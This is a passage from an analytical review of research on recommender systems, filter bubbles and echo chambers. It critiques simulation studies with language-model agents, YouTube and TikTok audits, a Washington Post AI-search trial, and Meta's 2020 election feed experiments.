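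This is a modest fall. If the peak had been 2.0, which corresponds to 7.4 equally common categories, a fall of 8.5 per cent would reduce that number to 6.2. Measuring from the peak also makes the fall look larger, because a fluctuating series usually ends below its highest point even without a trend.

The feedback loop may not have caused the decline, because exposure would narrow in the same way if every agent had a fixed taste and the recommender learned it. The recommender starts with little data on the agents, so its early lists are partly guesswork and cover many categories. As data accumulate, it recommends more of what each agent likes. Chaney and colleagues addressed this ambiguity by comparing a system that trained once with one that kept retraining. A comparable run of RecAgent would stop retraining the recommender after the first few rounds while the agents kept using it.

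Agent4Rec's experiment has the same problem and used fewer rounds. Zhang and colleagues divided the films into four equal parts and ran four rounds, retraining the recommender after each. The average number of genres recommended to an agent fell, and the share of the leading genre rose.

In SimTok, variety dropped sharply in the first few rounds. The entropy of what agents watched partly recovered when the prompt gave them a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or seeking information, but stayed low when it instead gave them scores on five personality traits. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that personality as a motive makes filter bubbles worse. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 20 agents, or to the wording of the prompts, since simulations of this kind can be sensitive to it.

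Sukiennik and colleagues also count how many agents are in a filter bubble, which they define as encountering fewer categories than the median agent. This measures inequality between agents and cannot detect narrowing that affects everyone. If all 20 agents went from eight categories to two, the count would stay at zero because no agent would ever be below the median.

### One population, four recommenders

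RecLoop's agents start from the purchase histories of real Amazon customers, and each recommender serves the same agents under the same rules. Yang and colleagues set the language model to give the same output for the same text, which removes one source of randomness. The recommenders are two older ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, and two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which produce a product's code piece by piece.

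The generative systems' performance relative to the older ones depended on the products and the measure. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between users' lists after 15 cycles, and the Gini coefficient of exposure.

| Recommender | Similarity, office products | Similarity, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first and last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
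| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

When two users each get a list of five products, sharing one product gives a similarity of 0.11 and sharing two gives 0.25. For office products, the generative systems clearly kept users more distinct. For toys, OneRec ended with the most similar users of the four systems. Both generative systems also concentrated exposure on a small set of toys from the first cycle. They were still the most concentrated at the end, although concentration had increased much more in the older systems.

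The generative systems also drew their recommendations from fewer regions of the catalogue, which category counts may not show. The first piece of a product's code identifies a broad region, and later pieces identify a product within it. For office products, the ten most common first pieces accounted for 27 per cent of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87 per cent in the last. The entropy of the first piece fell by 54 per cent but that of the last piece fell by only 13 per cent, so users were still getting different products within this smaller set of regions.

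Yang and colleagues write that each agent selects one of the five products in every cycle. The prompt in their appendix asks for exactly one but then allows the agent to select none, so the rule may have been looser than they describe. If agents did always pick something, no agent ever rejected a whole list. An agent shown five staplers it didn't want would still pick one, and the next round of training would treat that choice as a sign of interest. Even if agents could decline, they couldn't search, see a second page or buy elsewhere, and none ever stopped using the shop.

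The real customers averaged about 11 purchases in the office data and 9 in the toy data, so after 15 of these forced choices, more than half of the recommender's data on an average agent comes from the simulation.

The agents' instructions also encourage narrowing. The prompt includes an agent's recent selections and an instruction to make decisions "consistent with your persona and previous interactions". Every five cycles, the language model updates the agent's profile to reflect its selections. This resembles the rule in Jiang and colleagues' model, where each click strengthens an interest, but here the strength of the effect is unknown. The effect is present with all four recommenders, so it distorts the comparison between them less than any estimate of how far real customers would narrow. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, noting that they did not calibrate the agents against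 real interactions and ran each configuration only once.

### Remedies and what they cost

The RecAgent study also tested two remedies. From round 20, either a random film replaced one of the five recommended ones, or each agent gained a new friend with different interests. Both remedies raised entropy, the random film more than the new friend, and combining them raised it most.

Random films succeed almost by definition, because Wang and colleagues measure the variety of what the system recommends, and random films are varied. Replacing three films instead of one raised entropy by a further 31 per cent. Replacing all five raised it by 53 per cent, but left none of the recommender's own choices. The agents' satisfaction ratings, given on a scale from 1 to 10, are more informative. They fell as random films became more frequent or more numerous.

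Adding friends is the more interesting remedy because it works through the agents' behaviour. A friend mentions an unfamiliar film, the agent searches for it and watches it, and the recommender trains on the result. More friends led to more variety, but the experiment did not test friends who share the agent's interests. Such friends might also increase variety if any extra conversation leads agents to search more, in which case the difference in interests would not be the reason.

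SimTok's results on the trade-off between variety and satisfaction are less consistent. In its main run, satisfaction (the share of videos that got a positive response) rose and fell with variety. But when Sukiennik and colleagues changed the training so that passively watching a video counted for more than liking it, satisfaction was at its highest and variety at its lowest. They also varied how many of the first videos matched an agent's stated interests, and conclude that fewer matches lead to more variety. Matching none or a quarter of the videos did give more variety than matching half, but matching all of them gave the most, with lower satisfaction. It is hard to explain why both extremes would produce more variety than the middle, and with 20 agents the pattern may not be real.

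Feng and colleagues report that mild randomness does not help at all, which seems to contradict RecAgent. They ran 200 agents for eight rounds with instructions to explore beyond their tastes, then ran the same agents with instructions to rely on the recommender. Their measure, called bubble escape potential, is

categories recommended to exploring agents / categories recommended to relying agents,

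averaged over the rounds. A ratio near 1 means that trying to explore makes little difference to what the system offers, which they interpret as a severe bubble. When they replaced 30 per cent of the recommendations with random ones, the ratio dipped slightly. It did not return to its original level until they had replaced about 70 per cent.

The two results are compatible, because the ratio can fall while variety rises. Suppose exploring agents get 12 categories and relying agents get 10, a ratio of 1.2. If random items add two categories for everyone, the ratio falls to 14/12, or 1.17, although both groups see more categories. The ratio also reflects more than the recommender's response to behaviour, since a random recommender, which ignores behaviour, had a ratio of 1.35. The exploring agents probably looked at more pages, because the researchers had also set their activity level to the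 maximum.

In one comparison, Feng and colleagues found that telling agents to explore slowed the loss of variety more than switching recommenders did. This fits the view that people's own behaviour matters more than the algorithm. But the researchers chose how strongly to word the instruction, and with milder versions of both prompts, the ratio for one recommender dropped from 1.24 to 1.05. The experiment shows that exploring can widen a feed, but it doesn't show how much real users explore.

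### Conformity, or any change of score

RecAgent's other main experiment concerns conformity. Five agents with many friends watch a film and may then discuss it with their friends or post about it. After every round, each agent scores the film from 1 to 10. The scores were spread fairly evenly from 3 to 8 at first and later clustered at 6 and 7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents' social relations influenced them.

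They also report that agents with more friends changed their scores more often. Their measure for agents with *i* friends is

AC(i) = (1 / 10|Uᵢ|) Σᵤ Σᵣ 1(sᵤ,ᵣ₋₁ ≠ sᵤ,ᵣ).

Here Uᵢ is the set of agents with *i* friends, and sᵤ,ᵣ is the score that agent *u* gives in round *r*. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the score differs from the previous round's and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up these changes over ten rounds and divides by ten times the number of agents, which gives the average share of rounds in which an agent changed its score.

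The formula counts any change, whatever its size or direction. Suppose an agent's friends all give the film a 7. If the agent moves once from 3 to 7 and then stays there, it has one change in ten rounds and a value of 0.1. If another agent alternates between 6 and 7, it has ten changes and a value of 1, although it was never more than one point from its friends' rating. A drop from 6 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 6 to 7.

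A measure of conformity should compare an agent with its friends. If *m* is the friends' average score in the previous round, the movement towards them is

|sᵤ,ᵣ₋₁ − m| − |sᵤ,ᵣ − m|.

If its friends are at 7, an agent that moves from 3 to 5 gets 4 − 2 = 2, and one that moves from 3 to 2 gets 4 − 5 = −1. This measure can still mislead if scores vary at random from round to round. An agent that happens to start with an extreme score will probably give a more ordinary one next time, which brings it closer to the average without any influence from friends.

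The experiment therefore needs a run in which the same agents score the same film over the same number of rounds without receiving any messages. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports one. If the scores still gather at 6 and 7, the language model's habits are the likely cause. If they stay spread out, communication made the difference, though not necessarily through conformity. Agents with more friends receive more text, and any new text can change a language model's answer. Friends may also pass on facts about the plot without giving an opinion.

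Further runs could distinguish between these explanations. In one, friends would send equally long messages about a different film. In another, researchers would replace the friends' opinions with favourable or unfavourable ones chosen at random. If the agents are conforming, their scores should rise after favourable messages and fall after unfavourable ones, whatever the film is like. These runs are easy to do with language-model agents because researchers can restart the same population and change only the messages.

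Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*. One hundred agents rated a film in turn, on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers varied whether agents had a personal profile and whether they saw the average of the earlier ratings. They used films released after 12 January 2025 so that the ratings would not reflect opinions already present in the language models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Mistral.

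| | No earlier ratings | Average of earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Tightly clustered and positive | Tightly clustered around the early ratings |
| Profile | Spread out, with no trend | Varied at first, then converging |

The top left cell shows that ratings can cluster when agents have no information about one another, so clustering alone is not evidence of conformity. In the bottom row, the ratings of agents with profiles stayed spread out until the agents saw other ratings. RecAgent's agents also have profiles, so messages from friends are a plausible cause of the convergence at 6 and 7. This remains unproven because Zhong and colleagues' agents each rated a film once, while RecAgent's agents rate the same film repeatedly as they accumulate memories.

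Language-model agents may also conform much more than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Salganik and colleagues' music market with 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices, and the rest were split into 16 separate worlds of 720, where they saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Eight worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight listed the most recommended first.

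The researchers measured how far each world's choices departed from those of the independent agents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the world and *q* its share among independent agents. All 13 models herded. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure with songs in random order, and four times with songs sorted by popularity. This does not mean that the agents conformed nine times as much. If two songs would each get half the recommendations independently, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80 and 20 gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large, but its divergence is nearly ten times as high.

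The comparison with people is also rough, because the human participants listened to real songs and their choices were measured by downloads. Comparisons between language models are more reliable because all the models did the same task. GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the sorted worlds, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability herded less. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the 2023 version of ChatGPT that RecAgent used, but it was weaker than most of the models they tested. If RecAgent's agents conform, they probably do so more strongly than human viewers would.

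## Do recommenders narrow what people see on real platforms?

Simulated users have narrowed their choices both with and without a recommender, so simulations alone cannot show what causes narrowing. Data from real platforms can help if they record both what users were shown and what they consumed. Researchers have collected such data in four main ways, each suited to a slightly different question.

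### What each method can identify

| Method | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What real people watched, and sometimes what the platform showed them | What the same people would have watched under another ranking |
| Automated test accounts | What the platform offers an account that follows a script | Whether real people behave like the script |
| Bots that copy real histories | What the platform offers after a real viewing history, and what the real viewer watched next | What the viewer would have watched with no recommender at all |
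| Randomised trials | The difference that one change makes between similar groups | The effect of any change the trial did not make |

Suppose a log shows that someone watched videos on ten subjects in January and five in December. The platform may have stopped offering the other five, or the viewer may have lost interest in them. A record of what the platform offered helps but does not fully separate the two explanations, because the offers depend on what the viewer chose earlier.

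Test accounts have the opposite weakness. An account that always clicks the top recommendation may end up watching partisan videos, which shows that YouTube recommends them. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that the recommender has added partisanship only if a similar person who ignored its suggestions would have watched less partisan videos.

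### An early result from MovieLens

Nguyen and colleagues used MovieLens logs and found that people who followed recommendations narrowed less than people who did not. Nguyen (2014) describes the method in a post for the GroupLens research group. The researchers used tags describing each film's content to measure how alike two films were. They discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which the site had prompted, and all ratings from the following three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before they joined. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never took any.

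The films that MovieLens recommended to each user became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films each user rated. Users who followed recommendations also gave their films higher ratings. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "the natural state of developing preferences" and that a recommender can slow it.

The logs support the claim that people's choices narrow even when they don't follow recommendations, but they are weaker evidence that recommendations slow this narrowing. Users decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. Users with only a few blocks are also more likely to have taken no recommendations, so the groups may differ in how much they used the site. Both groups saw MovieLens's lists, so comparing them doesn't show what happens without a recommender.

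### Who reaches extreme channels on YouTube

On YouTube, critics have worried most about "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people step by step to extremist videos. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) looked for rabbit holes in the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube displayed. The researchers compared mainstream media channels with "alternative" channels, similar to what others call anti-woke, and "extremist" channels, which are close to the far right.

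| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15.4% | 6.1% | 43.5% |
| Share of all video views | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Share of participants who account for 80% of these views | 1.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Views from people who subscribe to a channel of this type | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Views that began from a page outside YouTube | 52% | 47% | 42% |

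The audience for alternative and extremist channels was small, and most of the viewing came from subscribers. Many viewers were not subscribers, but they watched very little. Among people who saw at least one alternative video, those who subscribed to no such channel averaged 0.2 minutes a week, compared with 62 minutes for subscribers. People who spent more time on these channels also tended to score higher on hostile sexism, which a 2018 survey had measured for most participants on a scale from 1 to 5. The study's model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone at the bottom of the scale and 383 minutes for someone at the top, although the second figure could plausibly lie between 76 and 1,933.

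Chen and colleagues counted a video visit as a rabbit hole if it met four conditions. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the new channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching, and they subscribed neither to that channel nor to any other of its type. People followed recommendations to alternative or extremist videos in 0.17 per cent of all visits. Only 0.01 per cent of visits met all four conditions, and these involved 3 per cent of participants.

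People also picked videos that were more extreme than the average recommendation. While they were watching an extremist video, 54 per cent of the recommendations on the screen led to alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74 per cent of those they followed.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not sending large numbers of uninterested people to extremist channels in late 2020. Chen and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound, partly because the extension did not cover phones. The count also leaves out much of the feedback loop, because someone who subscribes after one recommended video no longer meets the conditions, however many similar videos YouTube then recommends. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of such material, and some participants may have subscribed because of recommendations before then.

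Rabbit holes are only one kind of narrowing. When someone watched an alternative video, 48 per cent of the recommendations were for other alternative videos, although such videos made up only 3 per cent of all views. Those viewers' feeds were highly concentrated, even if they had chosen this by subscribing.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate YouTube's influence from the viewer's. They selected 125 viewing histories, each of 120 videos, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and the other 93 came from the small group who watched mainly far-right news.

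Four bots, each with its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real viewer's next 60 videos. The others let YouTube decide. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers gave every video the political score of its channel and calculated

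gap = score of the real viewer's videos − score of the bot's videos.

A positive gap for a right-wing viewer means the bot's videos were less partisan than the person's. The gaps were small for centrist viewers, but for far-right viewers they were positive and grew with the amount of far-right material in their history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty such videos add 0.04 to 0.06, which is large given the scores' standard deviation of 0.08. A further experiment with mainly far-left viewers gave similar results.

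The study also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. The sidebar took about 30 videos to resemble a centrist viewer's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots first watched 120 far-right videos, the sidebar adapted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

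Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, makes it more moderate. Bots that followed only recommendations watched less partisan content than heavy partisans chose to watch. But the human viewers also used YouTube's recommender, so the comparison does not show what they would have watched without it.

A recommender can increase a person's far-right viewing even if a bot that clicks at random on the same recommendations watches less far-right content than the person does. Suppose far-right videos make up 40 per cent of the recommendations, and the person is 3.5 times as likely to click on one of these as on any other video. Far-right videos then receive 70 per cent of the person's clicks but only 40 per cent of the bot's, so the recommender appears to have a moderating effect. If an unpersonalised list would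 have contained only 20 per cent far-right videos, they would have received 47 per cent of the person's clicks, so the recommender has raised the person's far-right viewing from 47 to 70 per cent.

The scores also measure political leaning, not variety. A bot that drifted from far-right commentary to only late-night comedy would count as more moderate even if its videos covered fewer subjects. The bots used the desktop site and compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the results may differ for people who watch on a phone over a longer period.

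### Changing what YouTube recommends

A randomised trial on YouTube suggests that the recommender plays a larger role. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users and recorded their recommendations and viewing through their browsers for a month. After a week, the researchers' software began to play videos from balanced news channels in a hidden tab for some participants, so YouTube registered an interest in news that these people had not shown. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a control group saw no change.

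The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news and people to watch more of it, and the effect outlasted the two-week treatment. They also made political recommendations and viewing less one-sided, especially among conservatives. The banner had no observable effect. Yu and colleagues report that recommendations influenced later viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations.

The groups differed only by chance at the start, so a difference in taste cannot explain why one of them watched more news. The trial therefore shows that what YouTube offers partly determines what people watch, and someone may watch little news partly because YouTube offers them little. This does not contradict the bot results, because a recommender can influence viewing without making it more extreme. The trial also does not show that ordinary personalisation narrows viewing, since every group had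 a personalised feed.

A recommender's effect on variety also depends on its instructions. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, took YouTube's sidebar recommendations for 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 people and had three language models reorder each list. When told only to match the person's history, the models put videos at the top that were more relevant but ideologically narrower than those in YouTube's own order. Two of the models also moved conspiratorial or extremist videos up the list for people who had watched such material. A prompt that also asked for diversity and for such videos to be demoted greatly reduced this effect. Nobody used the reordered lists, so the results concern possible exposure, not viewing.

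According to Ghasemian and colleagues, recent audits of YouTube found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing. Their own experiment suggests that this result depends on how YouTube currently ranks videos, and that a system built only to match people's past viewing could narrow exposure more.

### Short-video apps

Short-video apps may narrow exposure more than YouTube's desktop site because the app selects most of what a person sees, but researchers have studied them less. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) found only a few studies of such platforms and attributed this to restricted data and the difficulty of analysing video. In one of those studies, Gao and colleagues examined Douyin, TikTok and Bilibili and concluded that their feed algorithms encourage selective exposure and clusters of like-minded users, though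 not equally in every culture.

Audits with test accounts show that TikTok adjusts feeds in response to what users do. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), Boeker and Urman found in 2022 that following accounts changed a feed most, then liking videos, then watching them for longer. This is evidence that personalisation makes feeds differ between accounts, but it does not establish that any single account's feed became less varied. The same paper cites an audit that found no rabbit holes leading to extreme content on niche topics such as war and mental health.

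Chinese researchers have more direct evidence of narrowing. The Tsinghua team's records showed variety falling for 57 per cent of active users, but this figure gives little indication of how far it fell. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the fall using language-model agents that browse the real apps, whereas earlier agents chose from lists inside a simulator.

Zhao and colleagues recorded two people watching a total of 1,719 videos on short-video apps and used an automated interviewer to ask each about their habits. They trained a model on the recordings to predict, from a video's images and sound, how long each person would watch it. The resulting agents used new Bilibili accounts, and the researchers counted how many categories appeared in every 50 consecutive videos. After 800 videos, the number had fallen by 20 per cent for person A's agent and by 40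 per cent for person B's.

These falls happened over only about two to five hours of viewing, judging by the two people's average watch times. But, as in the RecAgent experiment, variety may have fallen simply because the recommender was learning a new account's fixed taste. A comparison with an account that watched every video for a random length of time would show how much of the fall depends on the viewer's behaviour. The paper describes narrowing across three platforms but tested variety over time only on Bilibili.

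The researchers also measured how hard a bubble is to leave. An agent first watched 400 videos in its usual way. For the next 400 it reversed its behaviour, skipping the kinds of video it used to watch longest and watching the kinds it used to skip. If *P* and *P*′ are the shares of each category in the two phases, and *M* is their average, the escape score is

½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*′ ‖ *M*),

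where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The score is 0 if the feed does not change and 1 if the two phases have no categories in common. A feed that went from 80 per cent football and 20 per cent cooking to the reverse would score 0.28.

| Platform | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

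Zhao and colleagues conclude that Bilibili is the easiest to escape. It does have the highest score for both people, but the order of the other two platforms differs between them. The test also needs a control agent that keeps its usual habits for all 800 videos, because any two batches differ somewhat by chance. With 100 equally common categories and 400 videos in each batch, chance alone would give a score of roughly 0.09, not far below Douyin's 0.11.

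The agents are also imprecise copies of the two people. Their predictions of watching time were wrong by an average of 5.1 seconds for person A, who typically watched a video for 5 seconds, and by 19 seconds for person B, who typically watched for 7 seconds. The study shows that feeds on a real app can narrow quickly around a consistent pattern of behaviour, but it is too small to establish how much they narrow for most users or to rank the platforms.

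### When variety and overlap both rise

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the *Washington Post* that measured both the variety of each reader's news and the overlap between readers. The trial tested AI answers in the newspaper's search tool, not a personalised feed. It covered 37,561 readers who searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned them to see either the usual list of articles or the same kind of list below an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles.

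The researchers sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics. They measured variety as the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied. They scored the similarity between two readers from 0, for no topics in common, to 1, for the same mix of topics.

| | Usual search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Equivalent number of topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 |
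| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Average similarity between two readers | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Readers who met at least one widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |

So readers' consumption became less concentrated, and they had more topics in common, as in the earlier example of two people shown each other's items.

Most of the change comes from counting an AI answer as something the reader consumed. Lee and colleagues gave each answer the same weight as an opened article and assigned it the average topics of the articles it cited. Answers made up 6 per cent of the words that readers in the AI group received but 42 per cent of their measured consumption. An answer citing five articles can also add several topics at once, even if the reader barely glances at it.

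When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, they found no statistically significant difference in how concentrated individual readers' topics were, and slightly fewer readers in the AI group encountered a widely read topic. The main results kept their direction but changed in size when the researchers gave answers half or double weight or estimated the answers' topics from the text. With a different topic model, the gain per reader was 0.32 topics instead of 0.97.

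Among pairs in which both readers had some measured consumption, average similarity works out at about 0.070 with the usual search and 0.086 with AI answers, an increase of about a fifth. In the published averages, similarity more than doubles. The published increase is larger because Lee and colleagues gave a pair a similarity of 0 if either reader had no measured consumption, and only about 60 per cent of readers with the usual search had some, compared with 89 per cent of those with AI answers.

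The trial provides better evidence about what readers were shown than about what they read. AI answers exposed each reader to more topics and increased the overlap in topics between readers, but they had little effect on the variety of articles each reader opened. Both groups searched a single newspaper's archive, so the trial cannot show what happens when an AI search engine chooses among publishers.

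### Why so many studies find echo chambers

The published research on echo chambers looks more one-sided than this mixed evidence would suggest. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies published through 2023 and classed 76 as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support.

Results varied with the definition of an echo chamber. Studies of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, usually found it, while studies of the content people see, particularly those that included newspapers and television, usually found little sign of echo chambers. Both findings can be true, because a person may share posts from only one party while reading news from several.

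Studies that use the same method also tend to define echo chambers in the same way. Of the 129 studies, 85 analysed social media data by computer. Typically, the researchers drew a network of who follows or reposts whom, used a program to divide it into clusters, and checked whether the members of a cluster agreed. Most of the 20 surveys asked people about all the media they used. The review is less clear about the ten experiments, since it reports in one place that most of them found echo chambers and in another that experiments tend to give mixed or inconclusive results.

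Even on one platform, the answer can depend on which behaviour researchers measure. A study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter found separate communities in one network of their connections but not in their retweets. On the Chinese platform Weibo, reposting was associated with polarisation and commenting with consensus. Surveys and network studies also give different results on whether politically active people are more likely to be in an echo chamber, perhaps because network studies cover only their activity on one site.

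The 76 supporting studies do not all show that recommenders narrow what people see, because Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, and many of the studies they count measured whom people connect with. Those connections can produce separate groups without any personalisation. The review's search terms left out "recommendation algorithms" and "selective exposure" because these returned more than 10,000 results. Most of the studies concerned Twitter or Facebook, which used to make data available to researchers. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that journals may be less willing to publish negative results.

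### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that recommendations influence what people watch and that feeds can become concentrated around a person's habits. But on YouTube since 2019, most viewing of extreme material appears to come from people who sought it out. No study described here compares personalised and unpersonalised feeds for similar people over a period long enough for tastes to develop.

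A platform could make that comparison by randomly assigning new accounts to its usual ranking or to one that ignores personal data. It would need to spend a year or more recording every item it showed and every item people opened. The accounts would need to be new because existing users' feeds and subscriptions already reflect years of recommendations.

Putting a few randomly chosen items in every feed would help separate the causes of narrowing. If people's clicks on these items narrowed equally in the personalised and non-personalised groups, their tastes would be narrowing for reasons other than personalisation. If the clicks narrowed only in the personalised group, the feed would be changing what people want. If the clicks stayed broad while the rest of the personalised feed narrowed, the ranking would be leaving out items people were still willing to watch.

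Outsiders can run smaller versions with test accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced a way to clone accounts in TikTok's mobile app, so that several accounts start with the same history and then use different feed controls, such as "Not Interested". Any difference beyond the usual variation between clones must then come from the control. Test accounts can show how exposure changes, but evidence on consumption has to come from real people. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the EU's Digital Services Act to get data from platforms for such research.

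In a long trial, some people would find the unpersonalised feed dull and leave, and those who stayed might have unusually broad interests. Researchers would therefore have to report how many people left each group, and ideally follow what they watched elsewhere.

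## Do narrower feeds change what people think?

A feed can narrow without changing anyone's mind. Many simulations have a built-in assumption that exposure changes opinions. In bounded-confidence models, for example, people move towards any opinion close enough to their own. Researchers can test this assumption by randomly assigning real people different feeds and then asking for their opinions.

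Most of these experiments took place in the United States. They measure views on political issues and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure this polarisation by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. To compare results from different questions, they express them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to just below the 55th.

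### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one of them, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe in their paper *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, consenting users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while the control group kept the usual ranking.

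The chronological feed changed what people saw and how long they spent on the platform. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the control group spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average US user, while the chronological group spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less time than the control group. On Facebook, political content rose by 15 per cent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 per cent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

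A second experiment dealt more directly with echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of those recruited, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics, including posts that weren't about politics. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives comparable figures for the chronological feed and for a third experiment, which removed reshared posts.

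| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From sources of the opposite leaning | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

Like-minded sources still supplied almost half of the chronological feed, so most of the like-minded content on Facebook came from people's friends, pages and groups rather than from Facebook's ranking. Facebook may, however, have suggested some of those connections.

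Demoting like-minded sources did not measurably change opinions. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, and seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with a plausible range from 0.001 to 0.111. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. People also engaged with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the demotion.

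The treatment may have changed participants' exposure to political content only slightly. It reduced like-minded posts from 143 a day to 92, but only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If the same share applied to these posts, the treatment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants also had television, other websites and conversations, and the usual ranking algorithm still influenced which posts their friends saw and passed on.

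Other experiments in the project also found little effect. Removing reshared posts did not significantly affect polarisation, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found the same for removing political advertisements for six weeks. A further experiment paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, with a range from almost zero to 0.062. This effect was not significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. If six weeks without Facebook has such a small effect, a different mix of posts is unlikely to have a large one over a similar period.

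### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While these experiments were running, Meta was also changing the ordinary Facebook feed through 63 emergency measures introduced around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

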